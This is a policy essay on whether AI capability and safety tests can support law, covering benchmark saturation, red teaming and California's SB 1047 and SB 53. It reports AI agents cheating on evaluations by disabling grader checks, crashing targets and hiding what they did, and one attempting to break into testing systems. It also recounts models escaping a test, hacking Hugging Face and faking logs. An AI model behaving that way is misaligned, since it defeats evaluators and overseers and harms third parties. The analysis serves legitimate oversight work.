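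AISI's short hacking tasks have reached the same point. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the limit that low partly because models succeed so often without it that AISI can't calculate the length of task they can handle.

Saturation is a bigger problem for researchers than for the imagined rule. If the tasks really represent a dangerous ability, any model that solves all of them needs the safeguards, however many other models solve them too. But the tasks are only a proxy for the danger. Once every new frontier model solves half of a set of attacks on undefended systems, the rule covers models that might fail against a defended network and can't distinguish them from those that would succeed.

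A regulator could bring in harder tasks, as the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety does with its crash tests. But a legal threshold of half the tasks would be a different requirement if the tasks were harder, so someone would have to justify it again. ISO usually takes three years to develop a standard, which would be far too slow for these updates.

### Tests that models cheat on

AI agents, which can run code and often search the internet, sometimes cheat on tests. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the evaluator built it. They searched old test records at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and found that some models had looked up solutions online and others had fooled the automatic grader, for example by disabling the checks their code was supposed to pass.

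On two public benchmarks, each kind of cheating appeared in 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the records. On an internal set of hacking tasks, the share was 4.8 per cent, because models had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. The true shares may be higher, because the search may have missed cases. At 4.8 per cent, cheating would add about two solutions in a 40-task test, enough to lift a model from 18 to the legal threshold of 20.

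AISI found many more attempts to cheat when it checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. In one case, a mistake in AISI's setup made the task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert.

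The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Hamin and Edelman counted successful cheating and AISI counted attempts. AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand and believes that cheating hasn't improved any model's results in them. This takes time and doesn't always make a test's results usable. Cheating seriously affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Asking the models is little help, because their answers to AISI often didn't acknowledge what they had done.

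Evidence is mixed on whether models will cheat more on tests as they become more capable. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common tasks, and the more capable models generally cheated more. AISI saw no such trend and thinks that how much a model cheats depends strongly on how it was trained, not just on its ability. Even if the rate of cheating stays constant, better models may find methods that evaluators don't notice.

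It isn't always obvious what a legal test should forbid an AI agent to do. A real attacker can search the internet and may be willing to crash a server. A crash should arguably count as a success if the rule is about damage, but not if it is about skill. Hamin and Edelman suggest that evaluators agree for each benchmark on what an agent may do. They would have to agree before the test, or the company and the regulator would argue afterwards about which solutions to disqualify.

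### Red teaming

A capability test has a fixed number of tasks, so its results can be given as a score out of 40, for example. A red team's findings can't be scored this way because there is no complete list of possible attacks. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, report that the field has no consensus on what red teaming should cover, how to organise it or how to assess the results. They think most teams focus on the model and neglect the product around it, including its users and other software. Most testing is also only in English.

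Without a list of possible attacks, it is hard to interpret a test that finds no failures. If testers drew 3,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and none caused a failure, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such prompts would. But red teamers pick the attacks they expect to work, and someone with a new idea may still succeed on the first try. So 3,000 failed attacks don't show how likely the next one is to succeed.

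There's also no agreed point at which testing should stop. AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says this time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold improvement, although every system still had some weakness. The measure is useful for comparing models when the same people attack both, but it would be harder to use in a law. No company could comply with a law that required testing until its red team found nothing, and a company with a weak team could easily comply with one that required 40 hours of testing.

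Evaluators also disagree about how risky the same AI application is. Ho and colleagues describe a NIST pilot in which 51 red teamers and 19 ordinary testers tried seven AI applications, and experts then scored the conversations. For one application, the ordinary testers rated the risk at 5.00 out of 10 and the experts rated it at 3.58. For another, the red teamers rated it at 2.24 and the experts at 3.52. NIST presented the difference as a benefit of using several methods, which is reasonable in research, but a company facing a penalty would want to know whose rating counts.

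A law can still require red teaming as a process. It could make the company report who took part, what access they had, how long they worked, what problems they found and whether it fixed them. Inspectors could check all of that, but they wouldn't know from it how safe the model is.

### Alignment

Alignment is further from a legal test, because there is no accepted quantity to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) left "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, out of its July 2026 guidance. Evaluators can count particular kinds of bad behaviour, as AISI did in its study of cheating, but that study covered one kind, in one sort of task, by AISI's own definition. Nobody has shown how to generalise from such a rate to what a model will do when it manages a company's accounts or helps with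 research.

Passing a test of how a model behaves proves less than passing a test of what it can do. Breaking into a system without cheating shows that a model can do it, but a model that behaves well in a thousand test situations may still behave badly in the next one. The situations that matter most are often too rare or too dangerous to stage. Models may also behave differently when something in a task suggests that it is a test, and NAAIMES points out that they may recognize a test without writing that down.

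A statute could require a narrower measurement, such as the share of runs in which a model breaks an explicit rule on tasks its developer hasn't seen. Regulators could track this share over time, but it would be a mistake to call it an alignment score or to treat a low one as permission to release the model.

### What a standard could fix now

A standard could already specify how evaluators report a capability test. NAAIMES asks them to record the exact version of the model, the company serving it, the settings, the instructions, the scoring method and whether safeguards were on, and to keep complete logs as well as the average score. AISI would add the limits on tokens, time and money, which only some organisations now publish. With these details, a second laboratory could at least try to repeat the result.

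The statistics are nearly as ready. Evaluators know how to calculate an interval, run several attempts at each task and report whether a score is an average or the best of five. A standard could also stop them from tuning their instructions on the tasks used for the final score, which NAAIMES calls one of the most common and serious mistakes. Its rule of thumb is to use 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for tuning and keep the rest for the final test. With 40 tasks, that would leave only 8 to 12 for the final test. Even with 12, the interval around a score near the threshold would be about 56 percentage points wide, so the imagined rule would need many more tasks.

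Checks for cheating are less mature, but a standard could require testers to look for cheating and report what they find. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. It recommends using AI tools to help read the records and telling readers how the review was done.

The threat, the tasks, the token budget and the pass mark are harder to write into law. A government can put a number into a standard, as China has done for chatbots' answers, but it can't work out which number to choose from good reporting. The tasks and the budget will also need replacing too often to be set by statute, so a legislature could instead name an institute to choose them and keep them secret. NIST has started a similar programme, in which developers don't see the test data beforehand. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* says that it will begin with models that handle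 both images and text.

Some lawmakers have already left the details of AI testing to others. The EU's AI Act requires developers of certain general-purpose models to use "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art, but in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) note that the act gives little guidance on what these are. They see the same pattern in the United States and think it is deliberate, because a detailed rule would soon be obsolete.

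### The case for requiring tests now

Ho and colleagues argue that governments should make independent evaluation compulsory without waiting for better benchmarks. Their article begins with a law school that nearly bought an AI system under a contract forbidding any "test or review" of it. They think that institutions are adopting AI much faster than they are checking whether it works, and that the laws to correct this already exist. US agencies must by law set goals, measure results and inspect what they buy, and could apply these duties to AI. White House guidance already tells agencies to test high-impact systems before use, but a new administration can withdraw it.

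Their preferred tests are also older than AI. A benchmark may show that a system answers questions accurately, but not that an office works better with it. An agency can test that by giving the system to randomly chosen staff and comparing them with the others. Ho and Martin were among the researchers who did this with an AI assistant for handling unemployment claims in Colorado. Claims reviewers liked the assistant, and it did better than past performance, but it didn't save time compared with the control group. An agency that relied on user feedback would have bought it for time savings it didn't deliver.

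This is good evidence that useful tests exist for AI in offices, where results are frequent and easy to count. It applies less well to the imagined rule, because nobody can give a hacking model to randomly chosen criminals and compare the damage.

Ho and colleagues also give examples of evaluation requirements that achieved little because agencies chose their own measures. US Customs and Border Protection reported that its system for flagging suspicious travellers and cargo had beaten every target. The targets included the system's uptime and the value of drugs seized, but not how often it flagged the wrong people. The Treasury, with more than 100,000 staff, has fewer than five people working full-time on evaluation. If a legislature requires tests without saying what they should measure or paying for anyone to check them, it could expect similar results.

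El Filali and Bedar argue from an engineering perspective that testing should start early, because small, imperfect tests already give useful feedback and teams often go wrong by waiting until a system seems ready. This is sound advice for a developer who wants to improve a product, but a regulator needs stronger evidence to fine someone.

Today's capability tests can support a law that adds duties after a high score much better than one that lifts them after a low score. Testing with a small budget or poor tools makes a model look weaker than it is. If the model still solves well over half the tasks, and a check of the records finds no cheating, the regulator has a solid reason to demand safeguards. A low score on the same test is weak evidence of safety, because a more determined tester might have got a higher one.

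Ho and colleagues reject the objection that compulsory evaluation would slow innovation. They predict it would make companies compete on results instead of marketing. One of their proposals, which doesn't depend on any agreed test, is for Congress and the White House budget office to declare "no testing" clauses unenforceable in government contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety. The law school got such a clause removed from its own contract, but only in last-minute negotiations.

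## California's vetoed bill and the argument over waiting for standards

In 2024 California nearly enacted a safety law for the most powerful AI models before anyone had agreed how to test them. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February. According to a summary by Bustamante, the Senate first approved it in May by 32 votes to 1, and Wiener amended it substantially on 15 August. The Assembly then passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Supporters and opponents argued about whether a legislature should wait for standards, though some of their arguments apply only to the version before the August amendments.

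### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapons attack that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against misuse and theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. The bill required the protocol to include a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and anything dangerous. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the model, keep records that would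 let an outsider repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

The bill would have let each developer choose its own tests, and it set no pass mark. A court might later have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care, considering how rigorously it had investigated the risks and how its protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. Good practice at a few developers could therefore have become a rough legal standard without any committee writing it down.

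Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. But the state agency responsible for the audit rules would have had until January 2027 to issue them. For up to a year, auditors would have had only "best practices for auditors" to follow. Brundage and colleagues still considered the rules for such work immature in 2026.

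Under the bill, a company could have been fined up to 10 per cent of what it had spent on computing power to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. These fines would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a company tested its model badly but no such harm or threat resulted, the attorney general could have asked for a court order but not a fine of this kind.

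The July version, which LegiScan's *Bill Text* reproduces, was stricter. Fines didn't depend on harm, and the protocol had to identify "specific tests and test results" that would give reasonable assurance that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk. A company could hardly have met this requirement in 2024, since even a low score on a capability test is only weak evidence of safety. The final version required only reasonable care in testing.

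The August amendments also dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the criminal penalties for false statements (Campus Technology, *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, 2024). But the final bill would have required audits sooner than the July version, which would not have required them until 2028.

### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

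On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She described the science of AI safety as "still in its infancy". She wrote that the bill required companies to follow voluntary guidance from industry and NIST "which does not yet exist", and made their liability depend on it. She urged the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

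Wiener replied four days later that NIST had just published a detailed draft on managing the risks of powerful models. The largest developers had already promised the White House, and then an international summit in Seoul, that they would do much of what the bill required. The bill could keep up with the field because it referred to guidance that NIST and industry would continue to update. Wiener argued that legislators would never pass any law if they insisted on waiting until standards were completely clear.

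Lofgren was wrong about what companies had to do with the guidance. In both the July and the final text, a developer "shall consider" guidance from NIST and other reputable bodies. A company could read NIST's draft, reject it for good reasons and still comply. Its liability depended on whether it had taken reasonable care, a duty that would have applied even if NIST had published nothing. The final bill did require the state's own audit rules and safety guidance to be consistent with federal guidance.

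*Setting the Record Straight*, a rebuttal from the bill's supporters, calls the House Democrats' claim about the lack of guidance false, partly because NIST had released guidance in July. In his letter, Wiener was more careful and acknowledged that NIST had not yet issued a final version. The draft was also a set of recommended practices, so a company could not have used it as a test.

Lofgren's broader point still holds after these corrections. The bill required a company to find out whether its model posed an unreasonable risk, and there was no accepted way to do that. The July version, which was current when Lofgren wrote, also required the company to say in advance which results would be good enough. Wiener removed that wording eight days later.

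Wiener was right that a duty to consider the latest guidance doesn't go out of date, but it also requires very little. The bill's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations was the part most likely to become outdated. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out that a few months after the veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less computing power. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute longer when it answers, which doesn't add to the training total.

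The bill addressed this by requiring a state agency to update the number of operations by 2027 and every year after that. But the agency could not lower the $100 million minimum, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the law until the legislature amended it.

The claim that waiting means never legislating is exaggerated. Lofgren had asked for further study, much less than complete clarity. Researchers and regulators have also produced standards good enough to put into law, such as those for encryption and crash-test dummies. But AI tests can become too easy within months, so a legislature that wanted a settled test could wait a very long time.

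Lofgren and Wiener also disagreed about the danger itself. Lofgren saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties and wanted more attention to harms that were already visible, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves named chemical and biological weapons as a possible threat from their models, and that California was considering separate bills on the other harms. But short of a catastrophe, the main evidence that a model could help cause one comes from testing what it can do. Lofgren thought the tests were too undeveloped to support a law, so the empirical evidence she wanted might not come until a catastrophe had happened.

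Business groups quickly adopted the argument about standards. On 9 August the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) joined the opposition because of the bill's "lack of developed technical standards and guidance" and repeated the mistaken claim that companies would have to follow that guidance.

The August amendments didn't persuade Lofgren. In a letter to the speaker of the state Assembly, she and Anna Eshoo, another California congresswoman, called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said there was no evidentiary basis for such a restrictive law (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They preferred controlling the physical tools that people need to make weapons, which governments can do without testing any AI model. They objected to the bill's core but welcomed its new public reporting requirements and supported its protections for whistleblowers.

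### The veto

Newsom's main reasons were different. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model's use involved critical decisions or sensitive data, and would apply strict rules to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

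In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that "safety protocols must be adopted". He mentioned that a federal institute was developing guidance and complained that the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, but he did not argue that California had to wait for technical standards.

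It is hard to get a consistent policy from the veto message. If small models may be as dangerous as large ones, California needed a broader law, but the request for more analysis suggests a later one. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener complained that the message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, also found the call for safety protocols hard to reconcile with the veto, since the bill would mainly have made developers write, publish and follow protocols of their own choosing. That describes most of the bill fairly but leaves out the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

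Lofgren welcomed the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), repeating that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and adding that they should come from the federal government. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Newsom turned to the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and other experts for the missing analysis. Their work led to a report in June 2025, and California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, later that year.

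### The case for waiting

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued against detailed rules on the grounds that nobody knew enough about AI models to write the equivalent of a brake test for cars. SB 1047 had no such rules, so his argument is a better explanation of why the bill was vague than a reason for California to have passed nothing.

Mueller and Yoo doubt that governments should write the tests at all. They would leave the work to private standards bodies that include companies, academics and civil society groups. They don't think this is ideal, but they expect it to work better than regulation in practice. They argue that the people who build AI systems know the most about them and see changes first, and that private standards apply across borders more easily than laws do.

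Governments have also chosen poor standards before. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let the police read encrypted messages. Few people adopted it, and the government dropped it after a researcher found serious flaws. When private standards compete, users can choose what works. Wi-Fi became the usual way to connect devices to a local network because it was faster and had a longer range than Bluetooth, which many people had once expected to fill that role.

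Wi-Fi is a weak example for safety standards, though, because manufacturers adopt it to meet customers' demand for devices that connect. A safety standard may cost a company money without improving its sales, as Mueller and Yoo concede about standards against discrimination. They expect other pressures to encourage adoption. Courts may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, and regulators can punish a company that falsely claims to follow a standard. Companies also want to avoid stricter laws.

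The threat of stricter laws influences companies only if they believe that legislators might act. A government that promises to wait for standards gives up some of that leverage. It also can't judge whether the voluntary system is failing unless it knows what companies are doing. Mueller and Yoo want governments to keep monitoring the field, which would be much easier if companies had to report how they test their models.

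Their answer to industry influence is also incomplete. Large companies can pay people to work on standards full-time, which most civil society groups can't afford. If civil society members made up only 15 per cent of a committee, ordinary consensus rules would let it approve a standard that most of them opposed, as long as the other participants had genuinely considered their objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants, which would protect the minority but could slow the process, and speed is one of their main reasons for preferring private standards.

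Mueller and Yoo also warn against writing standards too soon. In the 1980s ISO, with the support of many governments, planned a complete set of standards for computer networks before engineers had much experience of what worked. The design proved too complicated. A rival group approved methods only after seeing them run in practice, and its protocols became the basis of the internet. Mueller and Yoo conclude that a premature standard may fail to gain users or give only an illusion of safety. This is a problem for any legislature that plans to enact whatever a committee produces, because that promise puts pressure on the committee to finish early.

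Researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University make a different argument, which people sometimes mistake for a call to wait. In 2024 Bommasani and 16 others wrote that the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. In July 2025 all 17, with three more scholars, published a fuller account in the journal *Science*. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani explains that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it does not paralyse governments.

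Most of what the group recommends could start at once, without a finished standard. Governments would require large AI companies to publish more about their safety practices. They would also encourage tests before release, with testers disclosing who paid them and how much time and access they had. After release, governments would collect reports of harm. They would also protect researchers who probe models in good faith, since many companies' terms of use forbid the methods these researchers need. The group also recommends stronger defences outside AI, such as checks by companies that sell biological materials, which is close to what Lofgren and Eshoo wanted.

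### The case against waiting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of proof can prevent people from gathering that proof. AI companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it to themselves. In February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

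Companies may also avoid creating evidence of risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about engineers who report possible design flaws by email, because the emails may later help someone who sues. A company that looks hard for dangers and writes them down can therefore be worse off in court than one that doesn't. A law that makes every developer document its risks would remove this advantage of not looking.

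Some risks are also easier to document than others. It is easier to show that a chatbot insults a group of people than that it is biased against them in subtler ways, and a danger that has never materialised leaves no record of harm. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues think those successes made engineers take warnings less seriously.

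They are also suspicious of the people who ask for more evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades arguing that the science was too uncertain to act on. Five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, including Meta. The article didn't disclose these ties, though the version in *Science* did list such interests. Casper and colleagues set a passage from a letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress beside testimony from a 1965 tobacco hearing and invite readers to guess which is which. This shows how easily companies can misuse the argument, and the Los Angeles business lobby adopted it within two days, but it doesn't show that Lofgren had misjudged the state of AI testing.

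Their most useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Scientific uncertainty may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce labels sooner, because they provide information.

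Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers. In February 2025 they found that the United States had fully put in place only one of the 15, a government institute for AI.

Casper and colleagues respond to two objections. Companies may find the paperwork burdensome, but the largest had already promised to do the most demanding parts. Companies may also fear that disclosure will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how democracy is supposed to work. They say less about what happens if courts can use a company's risk reports against it. Lawyers will probably help write the reports, which may then become less candid.

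The distinction also partly answers Newsom's complaint about thresholds based on size and cost. A crude threshold does little damage in a reporting law, because if the law covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer only has some extra paperwork. Mistakenly banning a model's release would do far more damage. But the distinction doesn't answer Newsom's other worry, that the law would miss small, dangerous models.

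### Which parts of the bill depended on a test

Some of SB 1047's rules would have produced information, and another would have governed which models a company could release. The two kinds of rule depended to different degrees on an agreed test.

| Provision in the final bill | Did it depend on an agreed test? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety protocol, report incidents and protect whistleblowers | No |
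| Keep test records that would let an outsider repeat the work | No, though different companies' results might not be comparable |
| Hire an auditor every year | Partly: an auditor could check that the company had followed its protocol, but would struggle to say whether its tests were good enough |
| Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes, unless a court could judge the risk in some other way |

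The first row drew surprisingly little disagreement. Lofgren and Eshoo supported the whistleblower protections and the public reporting, Bommasani's group recommends more disclosure, and Casper and colleagues want every measure in the row. People could still object to the cost or prefer a federal law to a state one, but missing standards are not a reason to delay these measures.

The ban on risky releases is harder to defend. After an accident, a court could have examined what went wrong and what other developers did to prevent such accidents, as courts do in negligence cases. But the attorney general could also have asked a judge to stop a release before any harm. The company and the state would each have brought experts with their own tests, and the judge would have had to decide whether the release was too risky, a question scientists had not settled.

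Supporters of the bill could answer that without such a rule, the company alone decides whether its model is safe enough. The strength of that argument depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be, compared with the loss from blocking a harmless model. Lofgren feared that developers would stop releasing models that anyone can download and modify, and that small companies relying on them would suffer. Wiener gave more weight to the danger of a new pathogen or an attack on the power grid. Better tests would narrow this disagreement, but people who accept the same results may still differ over how much risk to tolerate.

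Waiting made the most sense for this part of the bill, and California could have left it out and enacted the rest. Legislators would then have had to decide when to add it. The *Science* article recommends "if-then" rules, which set out in advance what a government will do if certain evidence appears. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive may still agree on how to respond. But evaluators must first agree on how to measure the evidence that triggers a rule. A disclosure law would give them more results to compare, but someone would still have to turn those results into a standard.

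## California's SB 53 and companies' own safety frameworks

A year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires each large developer to write and publish its own safety framework, and the state can fine a company that doesn't follow it. The law doesn't set a test for AI models or define a passing result. A committee analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

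### What the law requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained such a model, or started to, and that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

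The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

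A company must describe its approach to ten topics. These include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it checks whether a model has reached them and which safeguards it then applies. They also include how it uses outside assessors, how it protects the model from theft and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally.

Another of the ten topics is how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name any standards or require a company to adopt one. If NIST published a good test for hacking ability, a company would still have to address national standards in its framework, but it could presumably comply by explaining why it preferred its own test. This requirement is a little stronger than the duty in SB 1047 to consider outside guidance, because the public can read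 the explanation.

SB 53 provides one direct way for guidance to become legally binding, though only for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then choose to follow that document instead, and if it does, failing to comply would violate California law, even if the document is otherwise voluntary.

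The statute is more precise about deadlines than about testing.

| What a company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments | Before release or at the same time |
| Report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering it |
| Tell a suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
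| Send the office a summary of risks from using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with reasons | 30 days after making it |
| Review the framework | At least once a year |

Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Only the attorney general can sue, and penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The law doesn't specify how to count violations when, for example, a company leaves out a promised safeguard for several months.

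### "Trust but verify"

SB 53's design comes from the expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on "trust but verify", an approach meant to protect innovation while putting safeguards in place. The month after the report came out, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would include disclosure duties drawn from the group's recommendations.

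Much of SB 53's content came from existing practice. A California State Senate press release describes the law as codifying promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntarily, so that every large developer would face the same obligations. But the companies had agreed to write safety frameworks without agreeing on what a framework should contain. The legislature wrote in its findings that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", yet SB 53 standardises only the list of topics and leaves the rest to each company.

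The law also provides limited ways to verify compliance. A company must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in its risk assessments, but it could apparently answer that none were. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger. Their reports may reveal that a company is ignoring its framework, but they help less when people inside and outside the company interpret the framework differently.

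### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

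The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project argued the high cybersecurity rating was enough to require them. OpenAI replied that they applied only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, so the safeguards weren't required.

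OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report published with the model. But that report was also unclear. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that the introduction described OpenAI as "activating associated safeguards", while page 29 acknowledged that OpenAI's measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

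Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to assess this and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Lofgren had complained that SB 1047 would make companies meet a duty nobody knew how to test. Under SB 53, OpenAI created the same problem for itself by making a safeguard depend on an ability it could not reliably measure.

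Under SB 53, a company has a defence for a misleading statement if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The text includes no such defence for a company that fails to comply with its framework, although the fine depends on how serious the failure is. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI might therefore be liable even if it sincerely believed its own reading. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether they should do the same with a framework.

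The law also gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. If a company promises to run a named test and stop at a certain score, the state can prove a breach more easily than if the company promises to take suitable measures. In the Chrysler case, the court refused to let regulators hold carmakers to a standard that relied on a loosely specified crash-test dummy. A developer that wrote the loose wording itself has a weaker claim of unfairness, but the state would have just as much trouble showing what the wording required. A company can also change its framework before a new model crosses a threshold. It must publish and justify the change, but it doesn't need the state's permission.

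The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing such laws but wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating. A week later, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme. His main public actions against OpenAI since then have been about a later, more serious event, so the dispute over the wording is still unsettled.

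### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test of their hacking ability, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs.

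OpenAI apparently had no duty to report the hack under SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold". The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

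OpenAI had set up its test to measure hacking, not to elicit deception, and the agents had falsified their logs. The fourth category might therefore have applied if the risk had risen enough, but the statute provides no way to measure the increase. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. In response to the criticism, the Office of Emergency Services said SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

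The hack also revived the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026), Nolan quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who said the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Other experts thought the models had reached "critical", the framework's highest category. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

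A model can qualify as critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or by inventing and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Johnston thought the models fit this category on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the flaws they had used might not be severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the category, but promised a technical report after its review.

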